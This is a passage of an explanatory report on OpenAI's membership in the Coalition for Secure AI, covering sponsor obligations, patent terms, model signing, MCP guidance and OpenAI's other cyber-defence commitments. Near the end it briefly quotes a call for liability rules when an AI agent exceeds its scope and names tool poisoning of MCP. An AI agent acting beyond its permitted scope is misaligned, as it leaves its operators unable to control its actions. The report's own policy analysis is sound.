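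Others have repeated or built on the papers. Molloy and Wampler (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol*, summarised the MCP guidance for the AI Alliance, though Molloy helps lead the workstream that wrote it. The *AI Incident Response Playbook* from RockCyber, a consultancy, bases its advice on the incident response framework and emphasises logging prompts and tool use early. Chuvala applied the Shared Responsibility Framework to Anthropic's services on a personal website about two weeks after the framework's release, and said nobody else had yet done so. None of these writers documents an organisation outside the coalition that put the guidance into practice, or one that had fewer or shorter incidents as a result.

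Activity on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again, is modest too. The agents workstream has the most stars on the coalition's page, with 120. The defenders workstream has 63 and the risk governance workstream 34. These figures probably understate the readership, since most security managers would download the finished papers from the coalition's website instead.

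## What has OpenAI done in the coalition, and what does membership oblige it to do?

OpenAI gave a statement at the launch, holds a seat on the Project Governing Board and has reported that it contributes to the coalition's standards. Little else about its role is on record. Membership requires OpenAI to pay dues, follow the rules of conduct and, in some cases, refrain from enforcing its patents, but OpenAI does not have to follow any of the coalition's advice.

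### The record by date

Nick Hamilton, OpenAI's head of governance, risk and compliance, gave the company's statement in OASIS Open's July 2024 launch release. His department checks whether the company follows laws, standards and its own policies. He said OpenAI aimed to contribute "our expertise and resources" but named no project, staff or sum of money. The other founders' statements were about as vague. By September, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Leadership Team* page listed Hamilton for OpenAI and Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer, for Anthropic.

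The next evidence of OpenAI's involvement is in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on 15 April 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Developers who take part in this voluntary scheme answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk. Asked whether it contributes to or uses technical standards for assessing risk, OpenAI replied that it contributes to the work of eight groups. One entry reads "CoSAI Security and Safety Standards", with no further detail.

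The coalition didn't announce its first landscape paper until June 2025, so in April OpenAI can only have been contributing to drafts, meetings or the budget. OpenAI also answered only half of the question, listing groups it contributes to but not saying that it uses the coalition's guidance. Hardly any guidance was available at the time.

OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (July 2025) includes statements from 23 members, about half of the total, but none from OpenAI. Ten of the 14 founders, including Anthropic, contributed statements. Microsoft, PayPal and Chainguard were the other founders that did not. Microsoft and PayPal were paying for the Premier tier at the time, so a missing statement is poor evidence that a company had lost interest.

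### Is OpenAI still a sponsor?

OpenAI is almost certainly still a paid-up sponsor of CoSAI. In November 2026 CoSAI still listed Hamilton as OpenAI's member of the Project Governing Board. OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) let a company hold a sponsor's seat only if it has paid its dues and signed a contributor agreement. Sponsorship lasts a year, and under OASIS Open's *Membership Agreement* (2025) both sides confirm each renewal in writing. If the listing is right, OpenAI has renewed at least twice.

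The page could be out of date, because Hamilton's biography hasn't changed since 2024 and still says "20 years of experience". But someone has been updating the rest of the page. Amanda Walker has replaced David LaBianca in Google's seat, Matt Saner has replaced Paul Vixie in Amazon's, and two founders, Chainguard and Wiz, are no longer listed. If OpenAI had left, whoever removed those two would probably have removed it too. It is more likely that Hamilton has changed jobs and nobody has corrected the entry, in which case OpenAI would still be a sponsor.

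OpenAI joined the coalition as a General Sponsor, like Amazon, Anthropic and Cisco, so it is not among the Premier Sponsors that OASIS Open named in June 2025, July 2025 and February 2026.

### Who does the work?

The coalition has not publicly named any OpenAI employee among the people running its technical work. The co-chairs of the Technical Steering Committee come from IBM and Anthropic. In the coalition's anniversary release, the named leads of the defenders workstream work for Trend Micro and Cisco, and the security start-up Adversa AI describes itself as a co-lead of the agents workstream. A Google engineer edited both supply chain papers.

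Those names show no leading role for OpenAI, but they cover only the people in charge. An OpenAI engineer could have drafted part of a paper, or reviewed one, without holding any of these positions. As a founding sponsor, OpenAI can also appoint a specialist to the steering committee, and the chairs' names don't show whether it has. The coalition's records should show whether OpenAI has done either, because OASIS Open requires its projects to keep contributions and mailing lists public and to post a note of each meeting's outcome. Contributors who represent an organisation must also name it in the agreement they sign.

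Anthropic is the natural comparison because it is also a frontier developer and joined on the same day at the same tier. Its employee Akila Srinivasan became co-chair of the steering committee in October 2024, and CoSAI still named Srinivasan in that role in July 2026. When elected, Srinivasan spoke of developing ways to "attest to the trustworthiness and integrity of AI models", according to OASIS Open. The signing paper later dealt with a similar subject. Anthropic also helped with the coalition's paper on MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools.

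OpenAI had the same rights as Anthropic and paid on the same scale, so the fee can't explain Anthropic's larger role. Anthropic had a special reason to help with the MCP paper because it created the protocol. A company's participation may also depend heavily on whether one or two employees are keen. Anthropic has put more visible effort into the coalition, but that doesn't show that its systems are more secure than OpenAI's.

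### What does a sponsor agree to?

Neither the coalition's launch release nor its *CoSAI Charter* (2024) contains a promise that members will follow the same security standards, so a customer cannot infer from OpenAI's membership that it follows any particular standard. The founders undertook to write frameworks and "champion" standardisation, and the charter leaves each member responsible for its own internal security. Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards*, published on launch day, nevertheless described the group's promise as each company following "the same rigorous security standards". In the same article, Heather Adkins of Google pointed out that the coalition was neither an executive order nor a regulation.

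Every sponsor signs the same short agreement with OASIS Open. The sponsor agrees to pay its dues, obey the bylaws and the antitrust policy, and respect the licences on the project's files. The agreement doesn't require it to follow a project's guidance. A sponsor may leave at any time and for any reason, without a refund. OASIS Open may end a membership for nonpayment or "for cause", which the agreement doesn't define. Neither side can be liable to the other for more than a year's dues, which for OpenAI is at most $31,500.

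The penalties in CoSAI's governance rules apply to conduct inside the coalition. A steering committee member who misses two meetings in a row without notice or a stand-in loses the right to vote until they attend two in a row. A member who breaks the code of conduct can lose their seat. The rules don't provide for audits of sponsors' security or penalties for ignoring the coalition's papers, so a company could vote to approve the guidance on signing models and still release an unsigned one.

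The most lasting obligation concerns patents. A company with a board seat promises not to enforce its patents against people who implement a specification the board has approved, if the specification can't be followed without using the patented method. This applies even if the company's staff wrote none of the specification. For example, if the board approved a specification for recording what agents do, the promise would cover any OpenAI patent on a method the specification requires. This stops a member from helping to set a standard and then charging everyone who adopts it. The promise outlasts membership for any draft the board approved more than seven days before the company withdrew. But a company can revoke it for anyone who claims that the company's contributions infringe a patent.

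The board's patent promise applies only to documents that the board has formally approved as specifications, a stage beyond an ordinary release. Even then, OpenAI would give up only the right to stop others from using the specification. It would not have to use the specification itself or provide one of the user attestations that a formal OASIS Standard requires.

OpenAI's own policies are more demanding. OpenAI said in its report to the OECD that a model rated "High" for dangerous capabilities must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" must have them before development continues. OpenAI can change that policy, but the policy does specify what the company must do in a particular case.

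### Should membership bind more?

There is a good case for leaving the guidance voluntary. At the launch, Adkins credited similar coalitions with the good progress in other areas of cybersecurity. Companies will probably share more about their weaknesses if nobody can use the resulting document to penalise them. Few detailed rules would suit every member, since the board includes a health insurer, several universities and start-ups as well as developers of frontier models.

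The early papers had a missing link and a mislabelled playbook, which is another reason to be cautious about a duty to comply. Such a duty would have required members to adopt guidance that was still being corrected, and might have made them reluctant to approve anything ambitious.

However, CoSAI's case for existing depends on people using its work. On its home page, *Making AI Systems Secure for All*, it argues that individuals, developers and companies "need to adopt common security standards". Yet members get the same public credit regardless of how many they adopt. CoSAI tells prospective sponsors that they can display its logo on their marketing material and build goodwill with potential customers. A customer who sees the logo could easily assume what Axios assumed.

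When a developer's security is poor, much of the harm falls on other people, for example if criminals steal a capable model and use it to attack hospitals. This weakens the developer's incentive to spend enough on security on its own initiative. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, made a related criticism when NVIDIA launched its alliance in July 2026. He told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. Little direct evidence shows that CoSAI had this motive, but voluntary standards can have that effect whatever the motive.

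I think the founders were right not to make the guidance compulsory, but they should have included some form of disclosure. The coalition could ask each sponsor to publish one page a year stating which papers it follows, which it doesn't and why. Flawed guidance would then do little harm, since a company could reject it and explain why, and customers would learn more than they can from a logo.

### How does OpenAI's practice compare with the guidance?

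Without such a disclosure, the comparison has to rely on what OpenAI publishes for other reasons. The Shared Responsibility Framework's list of five things for customers to request from a provider is a convenient standard. OpenAI's 2025 report to the OECD covers most of the five to some extent.

| What CoSAI tells customers to request | What OpenAI reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Model cards | It publishes system cards, including for GPT-4o and o1 |
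| Training data documentation | It describes its filters, which remove pirated, duplicate and some personal material |
| Bias evaluations | It compares performance across demographic groups and describes some of its metrics in system cards and research |
| Results of simulated attacks | More than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o before release, and the system card describes their work |
| List of software components | None in its answers on risk and testing |

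OpenAI also reported that it monitors its agents in real time and that the security company SpecterOps simulates attacks on OpenAI's office networks, cloud and production systems. Both practices fit the coalition's advice to defenders, but OpenAI can't have been following the framework, which CoSAI published a year later. OpenAI said its approach to risk aligned with ISO 27001, an international information security standard, and with guidance from NIST. The practices most likely overlap because OpenAI and the coalition were both drawing on what large technology companies already did.

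Model signing would be a better test because the coalition recommends a particular format that outsiders can check for. Anyone who downloads one of OpenAI's open-weight models can look for a signature file beside the weights. NVIDIA and IBM are documented adopters, but the same check still has to be done for OpenAI. A valid signature would show that OpenAI had reached the lowest of the coalition's three levels for those models, but it would show nothing about the closed models behind ChatGPT.

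A company's description of its own security also has limits. In early July 2024, two weeks before the coalition's launch, the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In July 2026, two OpenAI test models reached Hugging Face's production systems. Members of Congress complained in a letter that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). No evidence connects either event to OpenAI's membership in the coalition.

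### OpenAI's other security commitments

OpenAI has been more specific about its plans elsewhere. In August 2026 it led an open letter calling for a worldwide effort to strengthen cyber defences before AI-assisted attacks become much more capable. Nearly 130 organisations signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and IBM, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*. The signatories ask every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, and frontier developers to give poorly funded defenders access to models, money and practical help.

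OpenAI added three commitments of its own. It would subsidise access to its Daybreak Cyber models for public bodies, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. It would let companies work with authorised partners to test their defences using its models and report weaknesses privately. It would also keep publishing security tools and findings. These commitments are also voluntary, but unlike a promise to contribute "expertise and resources", they include something an outsider could check, such as whether a water company got the cheaper access.

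The letter's subject is close to Workstream 2's original task, which the workstream has largely set aside. OpenAI sells models to defenders, so it had a commercial reason to take up the subject. It did so through a separate campaign under its own name.

OpenAI's most visible work on agents is at the Agentic AI Foundation, which supports open protocols and tools for agents. The foundation's *Governing Board* page lists Nick Cooper, OpenAI's technical lead for protocols and a core maintainer of MCP. OpenAI also has a place on the foundation's technical committee. In its post about the foundation, OpenAI said it adopted MCP early and built ChatGPT's connectors and apps on it.

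CoSAI publishes security advice about MCP, while OpenAI helps maintain the protocol and uses it in its main product, ChatGPT. A flaw in MCP could become a flaw in ChatGPT, so OpenAI has a stronger reason to assign engineers to the protocol than to help write a paper about it. If the maintainers changed the protocol to fix a design problem CoSAI identified, such as tool poisoning, developers would need CoSAI's advice less.

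When NVIDIA launched its Open Secure AI Alliance without OpenAI, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table". He also said the industry needed agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its scope. OpenAI's membership of CoSAI doesn't explain its absence from the alliance, since several companies belong to both groups.
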